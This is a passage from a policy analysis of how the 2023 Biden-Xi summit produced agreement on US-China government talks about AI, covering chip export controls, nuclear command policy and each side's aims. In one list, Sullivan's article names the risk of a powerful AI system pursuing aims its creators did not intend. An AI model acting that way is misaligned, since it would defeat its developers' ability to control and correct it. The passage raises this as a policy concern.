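Sullivan's interest in AI is easier to trace. He said in a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, that he had met the heads of all the leading AI companies while in office, and that demonstrations of language models early in his tenure had made an impression on him. The host, Nathan Labenz, credits him in the introduction with "initiating" the AI dialogue with China, but this is Labenz's own description and adds no evidence about who proposed the talks.

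The contribution of Sullivan's staff at the National Security Council is less clear. Rush Doshi, a China specialist there, attended the meetings with Wang. He told Sevastopulo that the United States used diplomacy to clear up misperceptions and avoid escalation, but the article does not quote him on AI. Kurt Campbell was the council's Asia chief, according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). Someone in that job would normally have had a say in preparations for a summit with Xi.

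Sevastopulo does not mention the White House officials who handled technology (Tarun Chhabra), AI (Ben Buchanan) and China (Sarah Beran), or Nicholas Burns, the ambassador in Beijing. A proposal for AI talks with China would ordinarily have gone to several of them, but he had little reason to describe that process in a newspaper story about Sullivan and Wang.

Secretary of State Antony Blinken helped prepare the summit. Sanger and Rogers (2023) reported in the New York Times article *Biden's Goal in Meeting With Xi* that he and Sullivan had discussed the summit with senior Chinese officials, but they do not link Blinken to the AI proposal in particular. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, later joined the American delegation to Geneva, according to The Times, which does not describe any work he did before Woodside.

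### The arms control officials

A second group of American officials had been approaching AI through nuclear weapons policy. In June 2023 Sullivan set out ideas for arms control that might include China, including having the permanent members of the UN Security Council notify each other of ballistic missile launches. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that such a basic pact could lead to others, including limits on AI. It also reported that Sullivan suggested requiring "a human in the loop" for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons.

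Five months later the State Department's arms control bureau discussed part of this programme with the Chinese government. Mallory Stewart met Sun Xiaobo on 6 November (7 November in Gupta's review) and raised missile launch notifications, the first of Sullivan's ideas. If she also raised human control over nuclear weapons, her bureau talked about AI with China nine days before the summit. A White House official mentioned arms control consultations to reporters on 9 November without describing their content.

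A State Department official told Wired that Washington hoped to discuss unreliable military AI with China. That subject is narrower than the "advanced AI systems" in the White House readout of the Woodside meeting, and closer to the accidents that Gregory Allen had wanted the two militaries to discuss.

The department had also just seen how hard it was to get governments to agree on language about nuclear weapons. On 13 November Bonnie Jenkins, its senior arms control official, explained why the United States had removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from its declaration on military AI. In remarks quoted by Breaking Defense, she said that many governments welcomed the passage, but others thought the connection between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion, and Washington did not want it to become a "stumbling block". By then 45 other countries had endorsed the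 declaration.

Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*, citing a Semafor report, says that Beijing declined a follow-on meeting to the November arms control consultations. China did send a delegation to the AI talks in Geneva. This makes it less likely that the AI dialogue simply grew out of the arms control channel. The Chinese government seems to have treated the two as different subjects, or at least found AI easier to discuss.

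### What reporters predicted between 9 and 14 November

The officials who briefed reporters on 9 November left AI off their own list of summit topics and, when asked, called it only "possible".

The officials may well have been keeping the AI announcement for the president when they gave that answer, so it does not show that the subject was still in doubt. They gave the same answer about fentanyl, although one of them had already said on the same White House call that the leaders would consider counternarcotics.

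Two days later, on Saturday 11 November, the South China Morning Post published a much bolder story by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*. Citing two unnamed sources "familiar with the matter", they wrote that the presidents were about to promise a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

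Specialists doubted that there would be a pledge. Bill Bishop, who writes the widely read China newsletter Sinocism, said he would be "shocked" by one. In *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, Bishop (2023) wrote that he had heard the two sides might instead agree on a working group, and that the Chinese side also wanted to use it to complain about technology controls. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Semafor that both countries had long had autonomous drones and were unlikely to give them up. He thought a nuclear agreement was more likely.

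Breaking Defense noted that US law arguably prevents a president from accepting a binding restriction of this kind without Congress. Before the announcement, Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told the outlet that the two governments might not yet be ready for a formal agreement on AI.

On 13 November, Sullivan previewed the summit at a White House briefing. *White House hopes Biden-Xi meeting brings progress on military communications* (Long and Madhani, 2023) reports his remarks on military contacts, fentanyl, Iran and Taiwan but does not mention AI. If Sullivan's later account is right, he had already helped prepare the AI proposal. Matt Murray, the State Department's senior official for APEC, said the same day that Washington wanted to "advance discussions" about AI in bilateral talks. Breaking Defense reports that Murray did not expect an "agreement" on the subject.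 His remarks suggested a promise to hold talks, but no promise about weapons.

On 14 November Semafor reported that the presidents would probably agree to a formal channel for AI talks. Its unnamed sources expected either Track 1 or Track 1.5 talks, and one thought the result might be a working group on "AI guardrails". Sanger and Rogers also expected a new forum, but said its purpose was to keep AI away from nuclear command and control.

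Semafor came closest to what both governments announced, which was talks between officials. Neither readout of Woodside contains a ban on any weapon, so Bishop was right to doubt the pledge. His warning about technology controls also proved correct. Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told The Times that the Chinese delegation quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Sanger and Rogers were right about a forum, but neither readout limits it to nuclear weapons.

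The South China Morning Post's sources may have mistaken an American aim for a finished agreement. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House was interested in talking to China about limiting AI in nuclear command and control. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the nuclear statement the presidents eventually made in Lima took "more than a year" to negotiate, which, taken literally, means the negotiation began before Woodside.

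His other accounts differ slightly. He told PBS that it took "nearly a year" and told The Wire China that it took a year "from San Francisco to Peru", which would put the start at the summit or soon after. The start date matters because it determines whether Biden's staff had already asked China for a nuclear commitment when the story appeared. Even if they had, there is no similar explanation for the supposed ban on autonomous drones.

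### How well the competing explanations hold up

Sullivan and his staff most likely brought AI into the summit preparations. An official said in September 2023 that the United States had offered to work with China on AI, Sevastopulo's sources said an AI dialogue was among the possible results discussed in Malta, and Sullivan later said he had personally helped prepare it. All of these people worked in the American government or relied on officials who did, so they shared an interest in giving the administration credit. The official's remark is the strongest evidence because it came before anyone knew whether there would be a summit or an agreement. It doesn't show whether the idea began with Sullivan, a member of his staff or another department.

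The arms control officials have a weaker claim to having prepared the agreement. They worked on related ideas and may have supplied the nuclear part of the American agenda, but their recorded meeting with China took place seven weeks after the Malta meeting. They could have proposed the subject inside the government before then.

Some evidence suggests that the idea came from Beijing. Glaser said that China had signalled interest in joining discussions about rules for AI, and Breaking Defense mentioned reports that China was "seeking an expanded dialogue" on the subject. Both accounts come from the days around the summit, and neither shows that Chinese officials raised AI before the Americans did in Malta. The talks still needed China's consent. The Pentagon had twice failed to get AI onto the agenda with the Chinese military before Wang and Xi agreed in 2023. Bishop's information suggests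 they agreed partly because a dialogue about AI would give Chinese diplomats a new place to object to American controls on chips.

Outside advisers are the least likely source of the proposal. Kissinger and Allison's essay appeared nearly four weeks after the official's remark about Malta, so it cannot be the reason AI was on the American list.

The unofficial dialogues had more time to influence officials. Such talks often precede formal negotiations, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nuclear weapons and poison pills*, which drew on people who took part in them. Sullivan told The Wire China that these dialogues help each side understand the other's concerns, and that this understanding "filters up" to governments. He was less impressed by their record on particular issues, and as of March 2026 he had not taken part in one on AI. He did not credit them with the proposal that he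 and Wang took to their presidents.

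## What Washington and Beijing each wanted from AI talks

Neither government's readout of the Woodside summit gives an agenda for the AI talks, and only the American one mentions risk. *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), the announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is two sentences long and states no purpose for the talks. Most evidence of the two governments' aims therefore comes from their existing policies, outside experts, and recollections that American officials published after the first talks disappointed them.

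### Preventing accidents with military AI

The Biden administration wanted to stop AI in weapons and warning systems from starting or escalating a war by mistake. The Pentagon had already asked the Chinese military twice to discuss the subject. Sullivan wrote in his 2026 article that as the two militaries use more AI, they make decisions faster, and the risk grows that a machine will trigger a conflict nobody intended.

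American officials wanted common rules for military AI rather than a ban. According to Breaking Defense, the Biden administration promoted voluntary standards partly to fend off a binding treaty against "killer robots", which would have restricted US forces. Brookings analysts, in a roadmap for the talks published after the summit, also thought a ban was unrealistic. Both militaries already used forms of AI in aircraft autopilots, targeting systems and intelligence analysis. The analysts suggested that the two governments agree on how thoroughly to test a system before deploying it.

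China's position on autonomous weapons left Washington little basis for agreement. Chinese diplomats counted a weapon as autonomous only if it had no human oversight and nobody could switch it off after launch. That definition allowed China to support a ban that would exempt almost every system a military might want. China abstained that autumn when UN member states voted 164 to 5 to put autonomous weapons on the UN agenda. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that China preferred an expert group in Geneva that works by consensus, which gives every state a veto. He also said Chinese diplomats often objected to the word "responsible", which they considered politically charged.

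The administration clearly held this aim in general, but there is less evidence that it intended the new AI talks to serve that aim, because the White House readout does not mention weapons in its sentence on AI. The presidents also restored several military channels at Woodside, and officers could have used those channels to discuss accidents.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States already had a policy on AI and nuclear weapons. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States had also made a similar commitment jointly with Britain and France.

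The policy covers more than the order to launch. "Informing" a decision includes giving the president warnings and intelligence, and "executing" it includes what the forces do afterwards. AI may assist at any stage, as long as people remain involved in the critical actions.

The main reason for the policy is the danger of a false alarm, in which an automated system could act on bad data before anyone had time to question it. The United States also cannot inspect China's command system, so it has to guess how far Chinese forces have automated it. A public promise from Beijing would not have removed that doubt, but it would have made Chinese policy clearer, and the United States would have given up nothing because it already followed the same rule. This last point is an inference from the policy, not an argument officials made at the time.

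American specialists expected an agreement not to let AI control nuclear weapons to be the easiest to reach. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to that. Brookings recommended that the talks aim for an early success by reaching a shared understanding that humans would make nuclear launch decisions.

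In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's director of technology, said that China did not accept the American policy that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Washington Times (2024). China first publicly endorsed that principle in November 2024, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported.

Sullivan gives two reasons for the difficulty. Chinese officials are sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would have exposed a difference between Beijing and Moscow. The second reason is unrelated to AI or chips, which suggests that China might have hesitated even if relations over technology had been good.

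This is the American aim with the most support from policy documents and named officials. It is still uncertain whether Biden's staff had made a specific request to China by the summit.

### The most capable models

The White House readout is the best evidence that Washington wanted to discuss advanced models, because it mentions no other AI topic. Biden told reporters after the summit that experts from the two countries would discuss "risk and safety issues", and that almost every major leader he met abroad wanted to talk about the impact of AI.

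Neither the readout nor Biden's remarks explain which risks he meant. Sullivan's 2026 article lists several:

- terrorists and other non-state groups using AI for cyberattacks, new biological weapons or disinformation;
- automated trading that causes a market crash;
- a powerful system that pursues aims its creators did not intend.

That list is only a rough guide to American thinking in 2023, since models had improved a great deal by the time he wrote it. But it helps explain why the administration thought China might be interested. A terrorist group with a new pathogen would threaten both countries, and neither could fully protect itself by regulating only its own companies.

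In a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan called such talks "a modern version of arms control". The United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated about weapons while building them against each other, and he thought the United States and China could likewise negotiate about AI while competing in it. He did not expect an agreement to end the competition, which he described as a "chronic condition" of the relationship.

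### Reassuring allies

American officials also wanted other countries to see them keeping the rivalry under control. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), held six days before the summit, one official said that responsible management of the competition was "what our partners and allies need to see". According to the White House readout, Biden told Xi that the world expected the two countries to prevent competition from turning into conflict. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he repeated the point to reporters afterwards.

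These statements are about the summit as a whole, and none describes the AI talks as a way to reassure anyone. But the talks suited that purpose well. AI was a new subject for talks between the two governments, and Biden had said that other leaders kept raising it with him. The talks also drew criticism in the United States, where critics argued that the country could not trust a communist government to keep an agreement on AI.

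### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

While it sought talks about advanced AI, the administration was trying to keep China from obtaining the chips needed to build it.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The second threshold mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. The department also restricted the sale of equipment for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce those chips.

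Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could no longer freely sell its best products in China. It responded with versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to stay below one of the export-control thresholds. Chinese companies could still use them to train large models.

The Commerce Department closed that gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange threshold and judged chips by total performance and by performance relative to size, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rules. It also extended the licence requirements to many more countries, and to companies anywhere that were headquartered in China, so that Chinese buyers could not order the chips from abroad. The changes formally took effect on 17 November, two days after the presidents met.

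Sullivan has defended the controls as a narrow security measure. He told The Cognitive Revolution that advanced chips were an "input" for military and intelligence power, and that the United States had no reason to supply them to a serious competitor. He acknowledged that the same chips had scientific and commercial uses. But he said that Chinese technology companies had close ties to the military, so the United States could not allow sales for civilian use while blocking those for military use.

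Sullivan's host, Nathan Labenz, objected that the justification for the controls kept growing. Supporters had first defended them as a way to keep particular military applications from China, then to keep it from building frontier models, and later to limit how much AI its whole economy could run. Labenz suggested that at some point Chinese leaders would be right to think the United States was holding their country down. Sullivan denied wanting to deprive Chinese people of benefits such as AI doctors, but he agreed that language models had changed officials' view of which technologies to restrict. He also said that denying China computing power would help the United States win the race to powerful AI.

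To a Chinese official in November 2023, US chip restrictions made an American offer of safety talks look suspect. Chinese companies needed the restricted chips to train the same kind of "advanced AI systems" that the readout mentioned. Because American companies were ahead, any agreement to slow or limit the most capable models could have preserved their lead.

Some ideas behind the two policies also had a common origin. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the export controls partly to "compute governance", the theory that governments can manage AI by controlling access to computing power. Many people in AI safety supported that theory because chips are easier to track than software. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that Americans who talked about safety and Americans who wanted to restrict China were recommending the same thing.

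Despite this suspicion, the offer may still have been sincere, since an agreement on nuclear launch decisions or on testing weapons would not have required China to give up any computing power. Administration officials saw no contradiction between the chip controls and the talks. On the November press call, one of them listed the updated controls among the administration's recent actions and then said that diplomacy was a way to "explain our competitive steps". They were not willing to bargain over the controls, however. At Woodside, Biden told Xi that the United States would keep stopping its advanced technologies from being used against it.

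### What Beijing wanted

Relief from the chip rules is the best-documented Chinese aim because the readout by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that Xi raised it himself. CNN (2023) cited Chinese state media reports that he also told Biden not to "scheme to suppress or contain China".

It is harder to show that Chinese officials chose the AI talks as a place to pursue this. The only evidence from before the summit is Bishop's remark, based on unnamed sources, that the Chinese side wanted to use the talks to complain about the controls.

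Chinese officials may not have expected the US to change its export controls. Brookings called any attempt to settle them in the AI talks a "nonstarter", given how firmly the administration held to them. Complaining about them could still have been useful, because it let China argue that a country that blocked others' access to AI had no standing to lecture them about safety.

China also wanted an equal part in writing international rules, and Xi had announced its own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, a month earlier. Tong Zhao said Chinese diplomacy on AI was still focused on "rivaling and counterbalancing" American efforts to set standards, especially for the military. Bilateral talks could help China gain an equal role if the Americans agreed to work from Chinese texts as well as their own.

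The evidence that Beijing wanted recognition as a leading AI power is weaker, since no Chinese official is on record giving this as a reason for the talks. It is an inference from their format. Direct talks between the two governments implied that China was the other country that mattered, whereas at Bletchley Park it had been one of 28 signatories.

Steadier relations were an official goal for Beijing. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout opens with Xi telling Biden that one option for the two countries is to "enhance solidarity and cooperation". It also lists AI among the areas for cooperation, which suggests that the Chinese government valued the talks partly as a sign of better relations.

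### What two Tsinghua researchers proposed

The fullest Chinese discussion of what the talks should cover came from Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, two researchers at Tsinghua University. They published it in the magazine World Affairs on 1 January 2024, and an English version appears in CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They were not speaking for the government, but they wrote within seven weeks of the summit, before the talks had begun and either government had a meeting to defend.

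Wang and Zhu thought the two countries had more room to agree on non-military AI than on military AI. For military AI, they suggested only modest steps. Each side could voluntarily explain its position more openly, and both could discuss how to prevent crises and avoid an arms race. They did not expect the major AI powers to agree soon on arms control for AI in strategic decisions.

As evidence, the researchers noted that the United States had removed the passage on nuclear weapons from its own declaration on military AI. They attributed the removal to the sensitivity of nuclear forces, the spread of AI into so many systems and the difficulty of inspection. Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department had attributed it to other governments' reservations. The researchers' explanation made the subject seem too difficult for anyone, including the Americans who had proposed it.

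They were more hopeful about civilian subjects. The two governments could try to write a common text on basic principles, since both supported human control over machines, opposed discriminatory AI and said that the technology should improve human welfare. Wang and Zhu offered Xi's initiative as a framework for such a text. They also listed practical areas for cooperation:

- comparing how each country governs AI at home;
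- exchanging methods and standards for identifying AI-generated video and text;
- working together against criminals and terrorists who use AI;
- avoiding the "misuse" of export controls, which they said could destabilise the global AI supply chain.

Wang and Zhu presented the last item on the list as an area of cooperation, but American officials saw it as a demand. Its inclusion supports Bishop's report that the Chinese side saw AI talks and chip controls as one subject.

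They doubted the extreme dangers that worried some American developers, and wrote that the idea of superintelligent AI wiping out humanity had "a certain color of science fiction and romanticism". But they accepted that the public expected the major powers to prevent a loss of control, and they wanted the talks to begin as soon as possible.

### Sullivan's account of Xi and Wang Yi

In an interview that The Times published in May 2026, Jake Sullivan said that Xi and Wang Yi accepted the need for cooperation in principle, but felt less urgency than the Americans and expected the process to take a long time. He said Chinese officials "naturally" viewed any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". He thought they were less convinced than Americans that AI with broad human abilities was coming soon, so they found talk of losing control of it "a bit abstract".

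The Tsinghua article supports much of this. In it, Wang and Zhu favoured talks in principle, considered the risk of extinction speculative and preferred to discuss AI already in use. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told The Times that Chinese leaders saw "multiple races" in AI and cared most about spreading it through their economy. Officials with those priorities would have had less reason to worry about a future system that only American companies seemed close to building.

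Sullivan, the American official who prepared the talks, held a position closer to that of the Chinese researchers who wrote about them than his account implies. In 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he took the extreme dangers of AI seriously, but that existential questions about it were "too imponderable at the moment" and he preferred to work on concrete security, economic and social risks. He and the researchers both wanted to start with more practical problems, but disagreed about which ones.

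Public Chinese statements are consistent with Sullivan's remark about a trap but do not confirm it. Xi's complaint about schemes to contain China was about American policy in general. In September 2026, during a US debate about AI safety, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). This shows the ministry was willing to treat American warnings as a tactic, but the accusation came almost three years after Woodside.

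The export controls gave Chinese officials a specific reason for distrust, even if they were not suspicious of Americans by nature. The word "trap" also obscures this, because it makes their reaction sound habitual.

Other Americans doubt that the Chinese leaders were convinced at all. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation to the 2024 talks, said in WBOI's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side was courteous but "chose not to take the AI risk seriously" and sought geopolitical advantage. In *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden administration official, calls China's stated concerns about AI safety performative. Daniel Remler, who was also in Geneva, told The Times that he doubted Chinese claims to be uninterested in the most advanced AI.

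Center and Remler dealt with the delegation, while Sullivan dealt with Wang and attended meetings with Xi. Both accounts could be accurate if the leaders approved the talks in principle but did not instruct their diplomats to make concessions. But Center, Remler and Sullivan all served in the same administration, and blaming Chinese attitudes also excuses the American side for the lack of results.

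None of the Chinese sources reports what Xi or Wang privately thought about AI risk. The closest evidence is indirect and dates from September 2026, when China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An unnamed US official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. This supports Sullivan's claim that Chinese urgency has risen since 2023. It also suggests that Chinese leaders may define the danger differently, as a threat to the party's rule as well as to human safety.

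### Where the aims overlapped

Both governments wanted calmer relations in November 2023, and promising to hold talks helped with that regardless of what their officials later discussed. Each could also expect to use the talks to raise its own concerns, which were nuclear weapons and advanced models for the Americans and chips for the Chinese. The presidents could agree to the talks without accepting each other's agenda because they did not have to settle one.

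The two sides also had some common ground on substance. Both governments said that humans should remain in control of AI. Sullivan and the Tsinghua researchers both saw terrorists' use of AI as a shared problem, and Brookings and the researchers both suggested work on how to label AI-generated material. None of these subjects involved either country's nuclear forces or access to chips.

The two sides were much further apart on the matters each cared about most. The United States wanted China to accept a rule on nuclear weapons that Chinese officials were not ready to adopt, and China wanted changes to export controls that Biden had just tightened. According to the White House readout, the two governments already had separate consultations on export control enforcement, but these dealt with explaining and applying the rules, and Xi had asked for the rules to be changed.

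## What was agreed on 15 November 2023

Biden and Xi agreed at Filoli that their governments would talk about AI, but they settled almost nothing else about the talks. There is no joint text, so the only evidence of what they agreed is each government's own account and the remarks of Biden and a few officials.

### Four hours at Filoli

Xi arrived at 11:15 am, and minutes later he and Biden sat down across a long table from each other, each with twelve officials. The formal session ended at 1:35 pm. The two presidents then had lunch, and at about 3:20 pm they took a short walk around the grounds. The times and names come from *Pool Reports of November 15, 2023* (Gangitano, 2023), the notes that a reporter for The Hill took for the White House press corps.

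Accounts of the meeting's length differ. Wang Yi said it lasted four hours, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023). The South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden, Xi Jinping, in first meeting in a year* reported that the leaders spent notably less time together than their three hours in Bali. Both may be right, since the formal session took a little over two hours, and lunch, the walk and the breaks bring the total to about four. Interpreters worked simultaneously, so the presidents did not lose half their time to translation as Sullivan and Wang had in Vienna.

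The American side included Blinken, Yellen, Raimondo, Kerry, Sullivan and three China specialists from the National Security Council. Xi brought Wang Yi, his chief of staff Cai Qi, the ministers of finance and commerce, and the head of the main economic planning agency. Neither list includes a defence official or anyone whose main job was technology policy. Tarun Chhabra, the White House technology director, was not at the table, and neither was anyone from the Chinese science ministry, which had sent its vice minister to Bletchley Park two weeks earlier. Sullivan and Wang, who by Sullivan's account had prepared the AI proposal, attended both the formal session and the lunch, where each president had only two aides.

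Before the press left the room, Biden told Xi that climate change, counternarcotics and artificial intelligence "demand our joint efforts", according to the White House's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China* (2023). Xi spoke next and did not mention AI.

The subject does not seem to have taken up much of the private discussion either. Sarah Beran, the National Security Council's senior director for China, was in the room and said that Biden "just very briefly touched on AI as a transformative technology" (Breaking Defense, *Still ways to go before mil-to-mil talks with China restart*, 2023). Wang Yi made it sound more substantial, telling reporters that the presidents had held "all-round discussions" on global challenges. He listed AI after Gaza, Ukraine and climate change, but did not say how long they spent on each. Beran's account is the better evidence on this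 point, because she had good reason to make her president's initiative sound important and did not.

### The wording of the commitment

In the White House's only sentence about AI, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need" to deal with "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer "through U.S.-China government talks".

The sentence makes the talks official, gives their purpose as reducing risk, and limits their subject to "advanced" systems, which it does not define. But affirming a need for talks is weaker than promising to hold them. The White House used firmer language elsewhere in the same document, writing that the leaders "committed to work towards" more passenger flights. A strict reader could say that the American text records a shared opinion about AI and only implies a promise.

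The Chinese text uses a firmer verb and states no purpose for the talks. Liu and Tan reported for Xinhua that the two heads of state agreed to promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation in various fields. The first item listed is 建立人工智能政府间对话 ("establish intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence"). It does not mention risk or safety, or limit the subject to advanced systems.

The official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs omits "establish" and refers only to cooperation in areas "including China-U.S. government talks on AI". Wang Yi used the verb when he briefed the press, so the omission is probably not significant. The English phrase "government talks" matches the American wording, and officials may have agreed on it in advance.

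China's readout mentions AI more often than the American one. It includes AI in the list of results and reports Xi naming it twice more, once with climate change as an "emerging" area of common interest and once alongside law enforcement and science as a field for cooperation. It also reports Biden saying that the United States is ready to strengthen cooperation with China on climate, counternarcotics and AI, an offer on AI that the White House did not record in those terms. In all four places, the Chinese text describes AI as something the two countries can work on together, not as a danger.

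Biden described the talks in a third way that evening. "We're going to get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues", he said in the White House's *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023). He gave the same purpose as the two readouts but left out the word "advanced" and referred to experts rather than governments. Taken alone, the remark could describe talks that included professors and company scientists. He added that the day's steps would help determine "what's dangerous and what's acceptable", which is broader than anything in the readouts. He took questions about Taiwan, fentanyl, Gaza and whether he still considered Xi a dictator, but none about AI.

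According to all three versions, the two governments would hold talks on AI. Only American sources support the claim that Xi agreed the talks should deal with risk. He may well have done so, since his Global AI Governance Initiative had called a month earlier for testing AI systems by risk level. But a Chinese diplomat could spend the talks on development, or on access to chips, without contradicting his government's text.

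Wang Yi's list of results is another clue to how China saw the talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes Reached* (2023) sorts more than 20 results under headings. Wang put the AI talks under "global governance", next to climate change, and the restored military channels under "military, security and law enforcement". If Chinese officials had expected the AI talks to deal mainly with weapons, they would more naturally have put them under the military heading. The White House readout has no such headings, though its AI sentence comes directly after the paragraph on military contacts.

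### What the presidents left open

The two governments had no joint text on AI that both could quote afterwards, although they had just shown on climate that they could write one. On 14 November, the day before the summit, John Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, released a joint statement that committed both countries to deeper cooperation on methane, according to the Pacific Forum.

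The two sides did not announce a date for the AI talks, though they gave at least rough timing for other subjects. The presidents wanted more flights "early next year", and an unnamed US official told reporters at Filoli that a framework for defence policy talks would be in place within "several weeks".

Neither government announced which officials would attend, or their ranks or ministries. The omission mattered more for China, where several agencies wanted a say in AI policy. Outsiders learned who would attend only when the delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) listed six Chinese bodies that took part, including the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration.

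The two sides listed no topics for the talks and did not indicate how often they would meet. AI is missing from the ten fields of working-level consultation in the White House readout and from Wang Yi's equivalent list. The most likely reason is that officials had already been assigned to those consultations but not to the AI talks.

The presidents made no public commitment on nuclear or autonomous weapons, despite the newspaper report four days earlier that they would ban AI from both. The unnamed official who briefed reporters at Filoli came closest to explaining why. According to Gangitano, the official called the AI result "basically early stages mechanisms" and said the Americans had stressed that the subject was "not yet ready for a declaration". It would need "more serious interactions" first.

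That remark rules out a secret declaration about as firmly as an anonymous briefing can. It leaves open whether China had turned down a text, Washington had not finished drafting one, or nobody had done enough work. It does suggest that somebody had considered a declaration, since otherwise the official would have had little reason to say that the time for one had not come.

### What a promise to talk requires

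The two presidents' spoken promise created a political obligation, and nothing in either readout suggests that they meant it to be legally binding. If China had never sent a delegation, the United States could have done little but complain. The promise was also easy to keep, because under the American wording a single meeting of officials would have satisfied it, whether or not they agreed on anything. The Chinese verb "establish" suggests a continuing dialogue, but without a schedule it would be hard to tell when either side had ended it.

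The promise did have some influence inside each government. Officials had failed for years to get AI onto an agenda with China, and now an American diplomat could cite Xi's agreement when asking for a meeting. Both readouts also record that the presidents told their teams to follow up. Beran said "we needed a signal from the very top" to reopen the military channels, and the same reasoning applies to AI, which Chinese officials had no earlier instructions to discuss.

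An instruction of that kind lasts only as long as the leaders want it to. On the day of the summit, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that nothing Xi told Biden would bind the next two presidents, "which is why you need laws" (The Washington Times, 2023). He was speaking at a screening of a film about a US–China war that begins with faulty AI. He and Representative Ted Lieu were promoting a bill to keep a human in the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

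A law would outlast Biden's presidency, but Congress can legislate only for the United States, so the bill could not have replaced an understanding with China. At most, it would have made the American commitment to one more credible. Markey's warning about successors held up reasonably well. In May 2026, after Donald Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to "launch" a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The word "launch" suggests that the earlier dialogue was no longer running.

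### AI among the other summit results

Most of what the presidents announced at Woodside restored something that China had cut off in August 2022. AI was the main exception.

| Channel | Status before the summit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-level military communication | Almost none since August 2022 | Both sides agreed to resume it |
| Defense policy talks, maritime safety meetings and calls between theatre commanders | China cancelled all three in August 2022 | Both sides agreed to resume them |
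| Counternarcotics | China suspended cooperation in August 2022 | Cooperation resumes, with a new working group |
| Climate | China suspended talks in August 2022, but the envoys were already meeting again | Joint statement on 14 November and a working group |
| Passenger flights | Far below the number before the pandemic | Both sides will work towards a further increase in early 2024 |
| Artificial intelligence | No regular government channel | Government talks, with no date, level or agenda |

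The table makes the military results look more complete than they were. Beran conceded to reporters that the two sides had so far only agreed to begin working out what to do. China had no defence minister at the time, so Lloyd Austin had no counterpart to call. Even so, the officials who would revive the military channels knew what those channels involved. The maritime safety meetings, for instance, had regular participants and a settled subject. For the AI talks, officials would first have to decide who would take part and what to discuss.

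The promise to talk about AI also did not require China to act against any company or the United States to change any rule. Under the counternarcotics arrangement, by contrast, the unnamed official said the Chinese would "go directly after specific companies" that make fentanyl ingredients, and Washington lifted its restrictions on a Chinese police institute in return.

Isaac Kardon, a specialist on the Chinese military at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) that China habitually suspends military contacts to show displeasure and later offers to resume them as a "concession". He saw the same pattern at Woodside. China could not use the AI talks in this way, because there had been no earlier AI talks to suspend.

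The terms required little of either government, which made agreement easier. It also makes the agreement poor evidence of how seriously either president took the subject, since a government that only wanted a pleasant summit would have accepted the same terms as one that cared deeply about AI risk.

The AI talks were new, with no permanent staff or calendar and few officials in either capital whose work depended on them, so they could lapse without anyone formally cancelling them. Older channels were vulnerable too. China cancelled the maritime safety meetings after 24 years. If Kardon is right about the pattern, the AI talks would also risk cancellation as soon as Washington showed that it valued them.

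### The first judgements

Matt Sheehan, Kardon's colleague at Carnegie, called the AI agreement "a modest deliverable" the day after the summit. He noted that neither side had explained the form or content of the talks and that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one. He still saw value in the talks. He argued that domestic rules in each country would probably do more than any treaty to make powerful AI systems safe, so the two governments should begin by learning how each other regulates AI and exchanging methods that work. For that purpose, they needed a scheduled meeting more than a binding text.

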